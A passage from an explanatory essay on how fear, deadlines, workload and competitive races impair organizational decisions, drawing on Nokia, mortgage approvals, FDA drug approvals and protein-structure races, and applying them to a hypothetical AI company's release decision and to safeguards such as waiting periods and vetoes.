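The Nokia interviews took place between November 2012 and February 2014, when everyone knew that the company had lost, so hindsight may have distorted people's memories. Managers may also find the account more comfortable than admitting that they misjudged the iPhone, because it lets top managers say that their subordinates misled them and middle managers say that they were too frightened to speak.

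To guard against this, Vuori and Huy asked for specific events instead of general impressions, and had people at different levels describe the same events separately. They also looked for documents written before the outcome was known. A 2007 news article reported that fear was driving Nokia's employees to join unions, and private notes that two employees wrote between 2005 and 2007 mention colleagues' fear. These documents make it unlikely that people invented the fear afterwards, but they are much weaker evidence on whether it caused the false reports.

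The researchers then showed their explanation to 23 informants, and 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 managers and asked especially for disagreement. Only 37 replied, and 34 of them confirmed the main findings. This support is limited because the confirmations came from only about a tenth of the managers who received the summary. In 27 follow-up conversations, 22 people said that by "fear" they had meant the actual emotion.

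A more serious difficulty is that this evidence comes from a company that failed. Frightened managers may well be just as common at successful companies, in which case fear does not explain Nokia's failure, however vividly people describe it. The chairman, whose shouting many informants remembered, was chief executive from 1992 to 2006, when Nokia became the leading company in its industry. Vuori and Huy also mention that Steve Jobs was afraid of Google's phone software and was notorious for frightening his own managers at Apple.

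They suggest that Jobs knew the technology well enough that his managers could not mislead him about it. Similar knowledge may also explain why fear did less damage at Nokia while phones competed mainly on hardware, which the company understood better than software. The idea is plausible, but they formed it knowing how both companies had fared. A stronger test would record what testers write and what executives hear at several companies before launch, when no one yet knows how the products will turn out.

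A later study of Nokia by the same researchers is more favorable. In *Regulating Top Managers’ Emotions During Strategy Making*, Vuori and Huy (2022) followed the company from 2007 to 2013, as it moved from mobile phones to networks, and found that other groups in the organization helped top managers contain their first emotional reactions to strategic options. The two studies cover overlapping periods, so a company can amplify its leaders' fear in one kind of decision and dampen it in another. But the later study has the opposite problem from the earlier one, because the researchers chose a change that succeeded.

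### Threat and control from the top

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed in 1981 that threatened organizations take in less information, centralize control and fall back on habit. In this hypothesis, known as threat rigidity, a threat alarms people, and their alarm narrows the thinking of top managers. People also communicate less freely, and middle managers depend more on those above them.

If the hypothesis is right, a threatened company will fall back on its habits, which won't necessarily make it ship more often. A company that habitually keeps to its schedule will ship, while one that habitually does long reviews may hold back a good model. The clearest sign of rigidity would be that test results make less difference to release decisions. Suppose that half of a company's new models are safe, and that in quiet months it ships 80% of the safe ones and 30% of the unsafe ones. Under threat,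 it stops using its test results and ships 55% of both. Its overall rate is 55% in each period, so an observer who looked only at that rate would see no change.

Centralized control can do harm even if the person in control is calm. When a strict committee hands its decision to a single executive, the rule change alone can steeply raise the chance of approving an unsafe release, as the earlier arithmetic showed. But an executive who takes over in an emergency may have good reasons, such as a decision that cannot wait for the next meeting.

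Vuori and Huy consider the steps of the hypothesis largely speculative. They point out that later tests used indirect signs of threat, such as low return on assets, changes in funding or upcoming union negotiations, and did not examine what different groups inside the organization perceived. This makes the results hard to interpret. A company with falling profits has less money, so it may cancel projects and require the chief executive's signature on every purchase even if nobody's thinking has narrowed.

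Clark Gilbert's 2005 research on newspapers facing online competition gave the hypothesis mixed support. Newspapers that saw the internet as a threat became more willing to spend money on it, contrary to what the hypothesis suggests. But they also ran their online business more like a printed newspaper, which fits the idea that threatened organizations rely on habit. An AI company that feels threatened by a rival might likewise spend more on testing but keep using the tests it already knows.

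Nokia fits the hypothesis only in part. Its top managers approved the main technical choices themselves and told middle managers who questioned the strategy to concentrate on carrying it out. But the hypothesis assumes that everyone in the organization sees the same threat, and at Nokia the leaders paid close attention to their rivals while most middle managers felt little threat from outside. Vuori and Huy conclude that the leaders kept to their plan because they received reports that it was working.

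An outsider could hardly tell these explanations apart, since in both cases a threatened company carries on as before, but they call for different remedies. Leaders who have stopped looking outside the company may benefit from more outside information. Nokia's leaders already had plenty but lacked an honest account of their own software.

### When hurry creates more hurry

The pressure at Nokia also slowed the work it was meant to speed up. Each new phone needed its own changes to Symbian, and developers had no time to rebuild the old system, so they patched it. The patches piled up and made the next changes harder. Phones came out late, and top managers responded by demanding that people work faster.

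One top manager said nobody broke out of this cycle because people always described a phone as one or two months from completion, so starting a six-month improvement never seemed sensible. The phones actually came out one or two years late. A company that makes the same forecast every month for a year can turn down a six-month improvement twelve times, and each refusal looks reasonable if the forecast is right.

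In 2002, Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning described a similar pattern at an internet start-up, where fast decisions created a need for still faster ones. They called it the speed trap. The same year, Rudolph and Repenning published a mathematical model of how a stream of minor, familiar interruptions can overwhelm an organization once too many accumulate. Its central idea is that pressure improves people's work up to a point, then makes it worse.

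A simple version with invented numbers shows how this produces a tipping point. Suppose that a launch team has $N$ unresolved problems, and that the number it resolves each week is

$$r(N) = 0.02\,N(40 - N).$$

With 10 open problems, the team resolves 6 a week. With 20, it works harder and resolves 8. With 30, it is back to 6, because people keep switching between tasks, waiting for each other and explaining delays. Suppose 6 new problems arrive each week. The backlog can stay level at either 10 or 30, but only the lower level is stable. If the backlog rises a little above 10, the team resolves more than 6 a week and catches up. If it rises above 30, the team resolves fewer than 6, falls further behind and slows down even more.

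Suppose a rival launches a product, and the company's response adds 15 problems to the usual 10. The team then has 25 open problems, resolves 7.5 in the next week, and is back down to about 12 after two months. If the response adds 22 problems instead, the team has 32 and resolves only about 5 in the next week. Four weeks later, it has almost 40 open problems and is resolving practically none. The two cases start only seven problems apart, and someone who visited the team in the first week would probably not notice the difference.

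Haste makes the team more vulnerable even before the shock. If rushed work creates an extra 1.5 problems a week, the usual backlog rises from 10 to 15 and the tipping point falls from 30 to 25. The team can then absorb a shock of only 10 problems instead of 20. The team still appears to be coping, because it resolves problems as fast as they arrive. But if more than 8 arrive each week, the backlog grows without limit, whatever its starting level.

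For the company in the opening section, the ambiguous test is one of these open problems. Somebody has to recruit more volunteers, run the tasks again and analyze the answers. An overloaded team may decide that the existing result is good enough just because nobody has time to do this. In the model, delaying the launch doesn't help a team with 32 open problems if new ones keep arriving at the same rate, because the backlog keeps growing. Removing 10 problems, for example by dropping a feature, would put the team back below the tipping point.

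The weakness of the calculation is that it assumes the shape of the curve. It shows that small troubles could have this effect, but not that any particular team has a tipping point or where it lies. The formula also leaves out people's ability to refuse requests, hire help or ship with known defects. A software company could look for a tipping point fairly easily, because most teams already keep lists of open and resolved problems. If a team resolves problems more slowly after a sudden increase in its backlog, the company should worry more than if the team speeds up, though it would have to make sure that the newer problems weren't simply harder.

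### When the decider is calm

A company can therefore make worse decisions under pressure even when the person deciding is not in a hot state. The executive who heard 17% instead of 40% was calm, and the overloaded team needed no strong feelings to leave a test unfinished. Nokia fits this pattern only partly, because its top managers were also afraid. One of them said they believed optimistic reports partly because the alternative, giving up their own software, was horrible. Still, Vuori and Huy judge the leaders' decisions reasonable given the reports they received.

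These effects can also last much longer than any one person's fear or exhaustion. Nokia's managers felt fear repeatedly over several years, when they met or thought about the people they feared, but they did not describe themselves as constantly afraid. A promise made in a frightening meeting, however, stays in the schedule after the fear has gone. A manager who promised a June date in February will probably feel calm by March, and will then have to choose between repeating the date and admitting that he should never have given it. The admission gets harder each month he repeats the date, while his colleagues build their plans around June.

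Vuori and Huy note that a lie in a business may go undetected for months, while a miscommunication on a flight deck has immediate consequences. A reassuring report about the ambiguous test would be even harder to expose than a false delivery date. Everyone can see when a product is late, but if the model could help an amateur build a weapon, the company might not find out for years, if ever.

The three tests of a hot-state error would miss this kind of mistake if the company applied them only to the executive, because she would look back in August and still think that shipping was right, given a 17% chance of danger. To detect it, the company could ask her managers to summarize the same fictional test result for her in a quiet month and again in a launch week, then compare the summaries. More lenient summaries in the launch week would point to pressure, while equally lenient ones at both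 times would suggest that the company always discourages bad news.

Filtering also weakens the case for writing the release rule early. Suppose the board decides in March that the company must delay if the chance of a real danger is above 25%. In June the executive receives an estimate of 17%, follows the rule and ships. The rule would have stopped her if she had heard 40% and wanted to ship anyway, but it can't help when she never hears the testers' own number. The managers who soften that number may also do so more readily if they know that anything above 25% will stop the launch.

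## Field evidence from lending, drug approval and scientific races

The Nokia interviews covered a single company, and its managers gave them years later, when they knew the outcome. Banks, drug regulators and research laboratories make the same sort of decision thousands of times and record the date of each one, so researchers can check whether the decisions change with the weather, the calendar or a rival's progress. These data cover far more decisions than the interviews but contain much less information about what anyone felt.

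### Sunshine and mortgage approvals

Cortés, Duchin and Sosyura (2016), in *Clouded Judgment*, used the weather to test whether loan officers' moods affect their decisions. Sunshine improves people's moods, but the weather on the day a bank decides on a mortgage has no bearing on whether the borrower will repay it. They used a confidential register of US mortgage applications from 1998 to 2010, covering 7,748 lenders and more than 2,000 counties. For each county and working day, they compared the share of applications approved with the average cloud cover between 8 am and 4 pm. They compared each day with other days in the same county and month, so differences in the local economy mostly cancel out.

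Banks approved about 65% of applications on average. The rate was 0.52 percentage points higher than usual on perfectly sunny days and 1.13 points lower on overcast days. The effect on any one applicant is small, but it adds up to roughly $150 million more credit nationwide on a sunny day than on an overcast one. A move from the 25th to the 75th percentile of debt relative to income reduced the approval rate by 7.4 percentage points, about nine times as much as a similar move in cloudiness.

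The weather on the day of a decision is unlikely to have affected who applied, because half of all applicants waited at least 28 days while the bank collected records from credit bureaus and other agencies. Cortés and colleagues also found no drop in approvals in the days after a sunny spell, which would be expected if officers had put off weak applications until gloomy days.

Sunny-day loans also defaulted more often, even after accounting for their slightly lower credit scores and larger size relative to the value of the home. Computer programs largely determined the interest rates, which did not vary with the weather, so the banks took on extra risk without charging for it. This suggests that the officers' judgment got worse, and not just that they became more generous. But the banks may also have lost good customers on cloudy days, which the data can't show because nobody knows how rejected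 borrowers would have done.

The study clearly meets the first test of a hot-state error, because the officers' decisions varied with a state that had no bearing on the merits of the applications. It provides no evidence on the second test, because nobody asked the officers beforehand how much the weather would affect them, though they would probably have said not at all. On the third test, approval rates returned to normal when the weather changed, as we would expect if judgment reverts. A stricter check would have the same officer judge the same application again on a different day.

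A good mood on a sunny morning is hardly a hot state, and it is milder than anything in the smoking or dancing experiments. The study suggests that even a slight change of mood can shift professional decisions a little. It doesn't show how much a strong fear would shift them, or in which direction. The officers were trained and licensed, and their pay depended partly on whether their loans performed, so experience and incentives had not removed the effect.

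### Where banks dampened the effect

The typical branch in the study had only one or two loan officers, so these decisions were close to one person's judgment under the bank's rules. Comparing kinds of loans and banks gives some idea of how those rules can affect decisions.

The effect of sunshine was strongest for applicants with low and middle incomes, whose cases needed more judgment. It disappeared for strong applications from households earning over $100,000, which are usually clear-cut. The effect was up to 50% smaller at large national banks, where decisions were more standardized, than at local ones. It more than doubled during the credit boom of the early 2000s, when banks had plenty of capital and, Cortés and colleagues suggest, monitored their officers loosely.

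All of this fits the idea that procedures that leave less to judgment dampen an individual's bias. But part of the difference between national and local banks may come from how the study measured mood. A national bank is more likely to involve someone in another city in the decision, and the weather there may be different. The local weather would then be a poorer guide to the mood of the people deciding, and the effect would look smaller even if moods mattered just as much. The study also doesn't measure how the officers would decide outside a bank, so it can't show whether a bank as a whole inherits, dampens or amplifies their bias.

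Deciding about the ambiguous test in the opening section takes more judgment than approving a wealthy borrower's mortgage. The weather result suggests that moods would affect how the company reads the test less if it had decided in advance how many volunteers it needs and how large a difference counts as a warning.

### Looking for projection bias in firms

Approving a thirty-year loan because today is sunny resembles projection bias, such as choosing next week's snack because one is hungry now. It isn't quite the same, because the loan officer is judging someone else's ability to pay rather than predicting her own future tastes.

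Carvalho, Gao and Ma (2019), in *Loan Spreads and Credit Cycles*, come somewhat closer, because they examine how lenders let present conditions shape their judgment of the future. They identified property owned by the officers behind large corporate loans and found that loan spreads, the extra interest a borrower pays for being risky, overreacted to recent growth in house prices where the officers lived. The officers seem to have judged a large company's prospects partly by their own neighborhood. This is again a mistake about the world and not about the officers' future tastes, but it shows that people can bring personal experience into a corporate decision with a lot of money at stake.

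Such studies also have to separate lenders' emotional reactions from their responses to real changes in risk. *Lending Next to the Courthouse*, a study of mortgage lending, explains that a bad local event may frighten loan officers, but it may also lower property values and make borrowers less likely to repay. Officers may therefore become stricter out of fear, because lending has become riskier, or for both reasons.

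A direct test of projection bias in a firm would need the design of the Amsterdam snack experiment. Researchers would collect plans that firms made in calm and pressured months for dates that turned out to be calm or pressured. Suppose firms planning in a calm month promise to delay 60% of ambiguous releases, while firms planning in a pressured month promise to delay 40%, though both expect to launch in a calm month. The 20-point difference would suggest that the firms were projecting their present state onto the launch month. The researchers would also have to check that the difference did not arise because the firms planning under pressure had riskier products or less money.

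### The December surge in drug approvals

Drug regulators have some deadlines set by law and some that exist only because a month or year is ending. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) studies the informal kind. It covers 3,312 new drug applications that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between January 1980 and September 2016. It also covers 4,871 approvals up to June 2014 from the European Union's central agency, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Portugal, Japan, China and South Korea.

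If approvals were spread evenly, each month would have about 8.3% of them. December had far more:

| | United States | Other countries | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of approvals in December | 15.07% | 21.06% | 18.64% |
| Average share in each other month | 7.7% | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| Extra approvals in the last ten days of a month | 45.5% | 50.5% | not given |

Approvals also rose before holidays. In the United States they surged in the week before Thanksgiving, but they did not in other countries. In the week before Lunar New Year they surged in the group made up of China, Japan and South Korea, but not in the United States or Europe. (Japan is an odd member of this group, since it has celebrated the new year on January 1 since the 19th century.)

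The American figures are probably more reliable because they use the FDA's own approval dates. For the other figures, Cohen and colleagues used the first date on which a drug appeared as registered or launched in a commercial database. The database might use the end of the year as the date when only the year is available, which would exaggerate the December surge, but this could not explain the surge in the United States.

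Cohen and colleagues also found that drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year, in both the United States and the European Union. The American estimate is less certain, as it lies only about two standard errors from zero. Drugs approved at the end of a month had a similar excess. Those approved just before Thanksgiving had more reports in the United States but not in Europe, as we would expect if the holiday itself mattered. In the American data, the pattern also held for serious effects alone, especially deaths.

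Doctors, patients and manufacturers often submit these reports voluntarily, and a report does not prove that the drug caused the harm. A popular drug will also collect more reports than an equally safe drug that few people use. The researchers therefore repeated the American analysis with measures of how widely people used each drug, and the result held.

They also tested several other explanations:

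- **Regulators might save difficult drugs for December.** The December drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or in how they worked, and allowing for the disease, market size and priority status did not remove the effect.
- **Companies might time risky applications to reach a busy, lenient office.** Under the FDA's usual review times, they would then apply in February, or in June for priority drugs. In a sample of 1,890 applications with known dates, drugs that were due for a decision in December had no more safety problems than others.
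- **The official rules might favor December.** The agencies' targets concern how long each review takes, and they differ between countries. The FDA reports its output by fiscal year, which ends in September.

The remaining explanation is what Cohen and colleagues call "desk-clearing", in which regulators hurry to finish their work before a natural break in the calendar. In support, they found that in years when December's share of approvals was 9 percentage points higher, drugs approved that month in the United States had about 10% more reported adverse effects per drug. The increase was similar in the European Union. December's share can be large because regulators approved many drugs that month or because they approved few earlier in the year, so it is only a rough measure of how busy they were.

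### Why more approvals need not mean a lower standard

A regulator can clear a backlog of applications by rejecting drugs as well as by approving them. To measure bias in Kerr and colleagues' sense, we would need to compare the share of decisions that are approvals in December with the share at other times. The researchers had data only on approvals, because they couldn't observe when regulators rejected a drug.

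The FDA approves about 60% of applications. Suppose it normally decides on 10 a month and approves 6, but approves 12 in December. If it decided on 20 that month, its approval rate is still 60% and it has only worked faster. If it decided on 16, its approval rate has risen to 75%. The surge in approvals is the same in both cases. The mortgage study could distinguish them because its register included rejected applications.

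The extra safety problems suggest that something about the reviews got worse, but the approval rate need not have changed. A regulator also decides the dose, which patients may take a drug and what its label warns about. Hurried reviewers could approve the same drugs they would have approved in October and still miss a dangerous combination with another medicine. Likewise, a company could release the same models in a busy week as in a quiet one but do less to restrict their use.

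Cohen and colleagues think that reviewers lean toward approval, and their reasons would apply to many companies. The number of approvals is visible at once, and the FDA mentions it when asking Congress for money, but when a reviewer rightly rejects a dangerous drug, nobody sees the harm it would have done. Drug companies and patient groups object to rejections right away, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear.

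The December results only partly pass the first test. The date is irrelevant to whether a drug is safe, but nobody measured the reviewers' state, so tiredness, excitement about the holidays or lack of time could explain the effect. The surge also recurs every year, so an experienced reviewer should be able to predict it. This makes an empathy gap less likely, though she may still fail to foresee how hurrying affects her work.

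One remedy the researchers propose would supply the missing third test. Drugs approved at the end of a year would go into a "holding tank" and get one more review in early January before they could be sold. If the January reviewers, reading the same file, often changed the dose or the label, that would be good evidence that the December hurry had distorted the first decision. They should also re-review some drugs from quiet months for comparison, because a second review will find a few mistakes at any time of year.

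### Did the December rush do more harm than good?

Cohen and colleagues say they can't tell whether hurrying leaves patients worse off overall, because patients who benefit from a new drug do not appear in the data on adverse effects. If regulators are usually too cautious, hurrying may bring their standard closer to the best one, even though it causes more adverse effects. They add that excessive caution would be a reason to relax the standard all year, not only for drugs that come up in December.

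They do estimate the harm, under simple assumptions. The United States and the European Union approve about 77 drugs each December, and drugs from other months average about 1,200 reported adverse effects each. A 20% increase therefore gives

$$77 \times 1{,}200 \times 0.20 \approx 18{,}500$$

extra reports for each year's December drugs. About 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which makes roughly 1,400 deaths. Other assumptions give as many as 9,000. Using a low value of $885,000 per life, the researchers put the loss at between $1.2 billion and $8 billion a year. These figures treat the whole difference as a result of rushed review and each reported death as caused by the drug, so they are much less certain than the surge itself.

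### Deadlines that Congress imposed

American drug reviewers had no deadline until 1992, when Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies in return for faster decisions. The agency had to finish nine out of ten reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. It had six months to review a priority drug and 12 months to review a standard one, and Congress cut the limit for standard drugs to 10 months in 1997.

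*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined how these deadlines changed the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, the study estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug not yet approved. With the six-month deadline in place, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its sixth-month level. Before 1992, the sixth month had fewer approvals than the months around it.

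Standard drugs provide even better evidence that the deadline caused the surge. Approvals clustered in the 12th month until Congress changed the deadline, and then they clustered in the 10th. The drugs themselves probably didn't become ready for approval two months earlier at exactly that time.

The researchers then took 337 drugs submitted from 1993 onward and compared those the FDA approved in the last two months before the deadline with all the others. The drugs approved just before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label, and 6.92 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. They also had more safety alerts. Companies discontinued particular doses of them somewhat more often too, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

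These ratios are large but imprecise. The reported standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. If 2% of the other drugs eventually left the market for safety reasons, the best estimate for drugs approved just before the deadline would be about 12%, but anything from 3% to 39% would be compatible with the data. Withdrawals are rare, so the result could change a lot if a few drugs had the wrong date or classification.

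### The dispute over the deadline results

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn had published a similar finding in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, and it led to a dispute with FDA officials. Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple responded in the same journal that year. In 2017, Schick, Miller and colleagues published a study of whether facts known before a drug's approval could predict later boxed warnings and safety withdrawals. Cohen and colleagues cite the 2008 response and the 2017 study as evidence against the robustness of the original finding. Nardinelli and Lanthier worked on both, so the two challenges are not fully independent.

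The 2012 article addresses some of the doubts about robustness. It covers a longer period than the original one and repeats the analysis after matching drugs approved just before the deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. It reports that the results varied somewhat with the statistical model, but that no check found significantly fewer safety problems among the deadline drugs. This is more reassuring about the direction of the effect than about its size. The article also predates the 2017 study, so it does not address it.

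The effect on timing is therefore much better established than the effect on safety. The December study, which used different deadlines and a different measure of harm, supports the idea that hurried approvals are less safe. But regulators did not assign approval dates at random, so drugs approved in a hurry may differ from other drugs in ways that neither study measured.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the harm may arise at the end of a review, when the agency finishes the label and consults outside experts. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained that they had to rush the labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadline rules were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed before the rules took effect. The evidence that drugs approved right before a deadline had fewer committee reviews was weaker, appearing in only one of two statistical models. A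 company's safety work before a launch may likewise be most at risk if it comes last, because every earlier delay leaves less time for it.

The deadline results are weaker evidence of a hot state than the mortgage results because the agency had an interest in meeting the deadline. Missing it could cost money, so even a calm official might have decided to finish on time and accept a slightly worse label. The fall in approvals after the deadline doesn't separate the financial incentive from fear of being late, because both would have disappeared once a review was late.

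Later warnings and withdrawals may not be evidence for the third test, even though the agency changed its own earlier decision. By then thousands of patients had taken the drug, so an official who adds a warning may be responding to new information.

### Racing to publish a protein

Unlike drug regulators, who don't have to worry about another regulator approving a drug first, scientists often have to worry that somebody else will publish first. This makes them more like an AI company with a close rival. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that scores the quality of each structure. One score is the resolution, or how fine a detail the experiment could detect.

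Hill and Stein's sample contains 20,434 proteins whose structure nobody had deposited before. They counted two teams as racing if the database showed that both had worked on the same structure at the same time, which was true of about 7% of the sample. They admit that this is a noisy measure of how much competition a team felt. Some teams may have feared rivals that did not exist, and others may not have known about real ones.

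To get around this, they mainly compared proteins by their potential, or how much attention a solved structure was likely to attract. They predicted potential from facts scientists knew beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it. The prediction was rough, explaining about 18% of the variation in the resulting papers' citation rank. A structure at the 90th percentile of potential was about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than one at the 10th, an increase of 60%.

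The high-potential structures, which other scientists most wanted to use, took over two months less to complete, in a field where half of the projects took a year or less. They also tended to be worse, with quality scores about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is like falling from the middle of the field to about the 24th percentile.

Hill and Stein checked whether quality fell with potential because important proteins are harder to solve. Controlling for the size of each structure hardly changed their results. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to solve a wide variety of structures. These teams have less reason to race, and they publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists. If difficulty alone explained the decline, quality should have fallen as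 steeply with potential in these groups as in others. It fell less steeply, which suggests that competition caused part of the decline. The comparison isn't perfect, because the groups may also differ in their equipment and methods.

Finally, Hill and Stein ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, describing projects and randomly varying how much competition there was. When a project seemed very competitive, researchers expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Hill and Stein treat this as further evidence that competition reduces quality. On the second test, the result also counts against a hot-state error, because scientists answering a survey are presumably fairly calm, and they correctly foresaw that a race would make them less careful. They might still underestimate how much, since the survey did not follow them into a real race.

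### When haste is rational

A scientist who hurries may be making a sensible choice. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal.

Suppose a team cares only about citations and expects 100 if it publishes first, but 79 if it publishes second. Two more months of work would improve the structure enough to earn 3 extra citations. If the chance of being beaten in that time is 2%, the expected loss from waiting is $0.02 \times 21 = 0.42$ citations, so the team should wait. If a strong rival raises the chance to 20%, the expected loss is 4.2 citations, so the team should publish now, even if nobody on it is afraid of the rival.

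The first test therefore gives different answers depending on what we think the decision is about. A rival is irrelevant to whether a structure is accurate, but matters a great deal to whether the team benefits from publishing now. Likewise, a rival's launch may be relevant to whether an AI company ships its model, but it should not change the testers' estimate of how dangerous the model is.

Rational haste can be wasteful for everyone else. Other scientists later re-solved many of the rushed structures and recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a completely new experiment, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that, at that price, this work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. It would have been cheaper for the first team to take its time. A company can likewise repair many software defects later at a higher price, but nobody can undo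 the harm from a release that has already helped someone make a weapon.

### Four causes that come together

The studies differ in how far they can separate arousal (fear, excitement or exhaustion) from a heavy workload, from targets for how much people finish by a certain date, and from rational haste:

| | Arousal | Workload | Output targets | Rational haste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages and sunshine | Likely, in a very mild form | Unlikely, as officers handled as many cases | Unlikely, as targets don't follow the weather | Unlikely |
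| Drug approvals in December | Possible, but nobody measured it | Likely | Possible, though only informal ones | Possible |
| Drug approvals before a legal deadline | Possible, but nobody measured it | Possible | Likely, with money at stake | Likely, for the agency |
| Races to solve a protein | Possible, but nobody measured it | Possible | Possible | Likely |

So the study that best isolates a feeling involves the weakest feeling and no deadline, while the studies with real pressure did not measure feelings. Even a study that measured stress might not separate its effects from those of a lack of time, because each can produce the other. A reviewer with too many files may become anxious, and her anxiety may make her read each file less carefully. Reducing her workload would then help whether the anxiety or the lack of time did more harm.

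Other remedies depend on the cause. Waiting until morning may help an executive who is frightened or exhausted, but not one who will still face losing the same customers. If a bonus depends on shipping by the end of the quarter, changing the bonus would help more than calming the executive down.

Holidays are particularly hard to interpret because they change both moods and workloads. *In the mood for a loan*, another study of mortgage officers, used the days around major holidays as one of its measures of mood, along with the results of the Super Bowl and a television singing contest. A football result is a cleaner measure because it doesn't change an officer's workload.

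A regulator could separate some of the causes by spreading its deadlines at random through the year, so that some fell in busy weeks and others in quiet ones. If approvals before a deadline were less safe only in busy weeks, workload would be the likely cause. If they were equally unsafe in quiet weeks, the deadline itself would matter, through fear or the penalty for being late. To distinguish fear from the penalty, the regulator could drop the penalty for some reviews but keep the date, and ask the reviewers each week how anxious they were. A company with only a few launches a year could not run such an experiment on its releases, but it could on smaller decisions, such as approving product changes.

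### How far regulators and scientists resemble companies

Drug regulators differ from an AI company in ways that could make deadline pressure either more or less of a concern at the company. Regulators decide about other people's products, earn no profit from sales, and have the stated purpose of keeping unsafe drugs off the market. If their approvals still cluster before a date that appears in no rule, a company that profits from shipping on time may well feel more pressure. But a company knows its own product better than a regulator does, may have to pay for the harm it causes, and can often change the product after release.

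Unlike experiments on snacks and cigarettes, the drug studies show that large organizations with trained reviewers, written procedures and files of up to 100,000 pages still changed their behavior as a date approached. Their procedures may have weakened the effect, but it is unknown by how much, because no one has measured what the same reviewers would have done alone.

Of these cases, the protein races have incentives most like those of an AI launch, and a hot state seems least necessary to explain what happened in them. A laboratory that promised in advance to spend two more months on every structure would produce better work but lose more races, and its rivals would have no reason to slow down. The structural-genomics groups could be careful because their funding depended less on being first.

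## Procedures that slow or divide a decision, and how they fail

An AI company can't stop caring about being first the way the structural-genomics groups largely could, because its customers and investors care. But it can change who decides on a release, when they decide and what they have to write down beforehand. Some psychologists think this gives organizations a large advantage over individuals.

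In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman writes that organizations avoid errors better than individuals do because they "naturally think more slowly and have the power to impose orderly procedures". He mentions checklists and a shared vocabulary that helps colleagues warn each other. In McKinsey's *What I learned from Daniel Kahneman*, a former collaborator remembers him saying over dinner that he was much more optimistic about organizations than about individuals.

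The claim that organizations think more slowly than individuals is doubtful. Blinder and Morgan's student groups waited for no more data than individuals did, and a company can let one executive decide overnight. The claim that organizations can impose procedures is more plausible, but many companies may not use that power. Kahneman himself thought that businesses pay little attention to how they make decisions, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

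### Cognitive repairs

Heath, Larrick and Klayman developed a similar idea in their 1998 paper *Cognitive Repairs*. A cognitive repair is an organizational practice that corrects for a known weakness in individual judgment. Chicago Booth's *Not Beyond Repair*, which presents their work, begins with a skeptic asking how people got to the moon if they are so stupid. The researchers credit the achievement to NASA as an organization rather than to individuals.

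Several of their examples come from factories. People tend to stop looking for the cause of a problem once they find a plausible one, so workers at Toyota learned to ask "why?" five times. In one case, a machine stopped because a fuse blew, the fuse blew because of an overload, and the workers eventually traced the overload to a faulty lubrication pump. At Bridgestone, a tire maker, people from different parts of a factory gather to watch others work. In four hours, a dozen of them identified 63 potential dangers with a new machine. Motorola does not let employees who have evaluated one product join the team that evaluates a similar one. The veterans review the new team's work only after it has formed its own opinion.

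The researchers think the most successful repairs tend to be simple, specific to one kind of work, carried out with colleagues, and invented by the people who use them. Simple rules are easier to remember and pass on, and people accept a rule more readily if it didn't come from management. But simple rules are also imprecise. Wall Street traders tell each other not to confuse brains with a bull market, which reminds them to take less credit for their profits but doesn't specify how much less.

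A board's release policy is likely to be complicated. Testers could add a simple rule of their own, such as never signing off on a result the day it arrives, and a colleague could easily notice when someone broke it.

These examples show that companies can invent sensible practices, but they are weaker evidence that the practices work, because we don't know how many of the 63 dangers a single good inspector would have found. Klayman also warns that intervening can make problems much worse. Balarezo, Foss and Nielsen (2024) describe how managerial practices could act as "organizational repairs" for biases that hinder learning, but their argument is also theoretical. The practices in the factory examples correct mistakes that people make when calm, such as stopping at the first explanation.

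A procedure that guards against hot states has to break one of the links between a person's state and the company's decision. The table compares four procedures that a company could use.

| Procedure | Link it should break | When it helps least |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | The passing state | When the pressure lasts until the launch |
| Reviewer without the launch target | The state that colleagues share | When the reviewer depends on the launch team's reports |
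| Written forecast | The misprediction | When the company has few past launches to compare |
| Veto | The decision rule | When the holder is under the same pressure |

### Waiting for a feeling to pass

The most direct evidence on waiting comes from the ultimatum game, where rejecting a low offer costs both players their money. In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) found that people accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered at once, but about 65% to 75% when they answered after roughly ten minutes. The published version (Grimm and Mengel, 2011) reports 60% to 80% for the delayed answers. If anger made people reject the offers, much of it apparently passed within those ten minutes.

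A full day's delay had a much smaller effect in a larger experiment. In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) recruited 1,250 people online, most of them students. Those who were offered 2 euros out of 10 accepted or rejected the offer, and 24 hours later they unexpectedly got a chance to change their answer. Some played for cash. To imitate high stakes, others played for lottery tickets that had the same expected value but could each win 500 euros.

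| Playing for | Rejected the 8:2 offer at first | Still rejected it a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery tickets | 27.7% (31 of 112) | 20.5% (23 of 112) |
| Cash | 42.6% (40 of 94) | 39.4% (37 of 94) |

Only the fall among the lottery players was statistically significant. Oechssler and colleagues conclude that people cool off when the stakes are high. This is encouraging for release decisions, but the whole difference is due to a handful of people.

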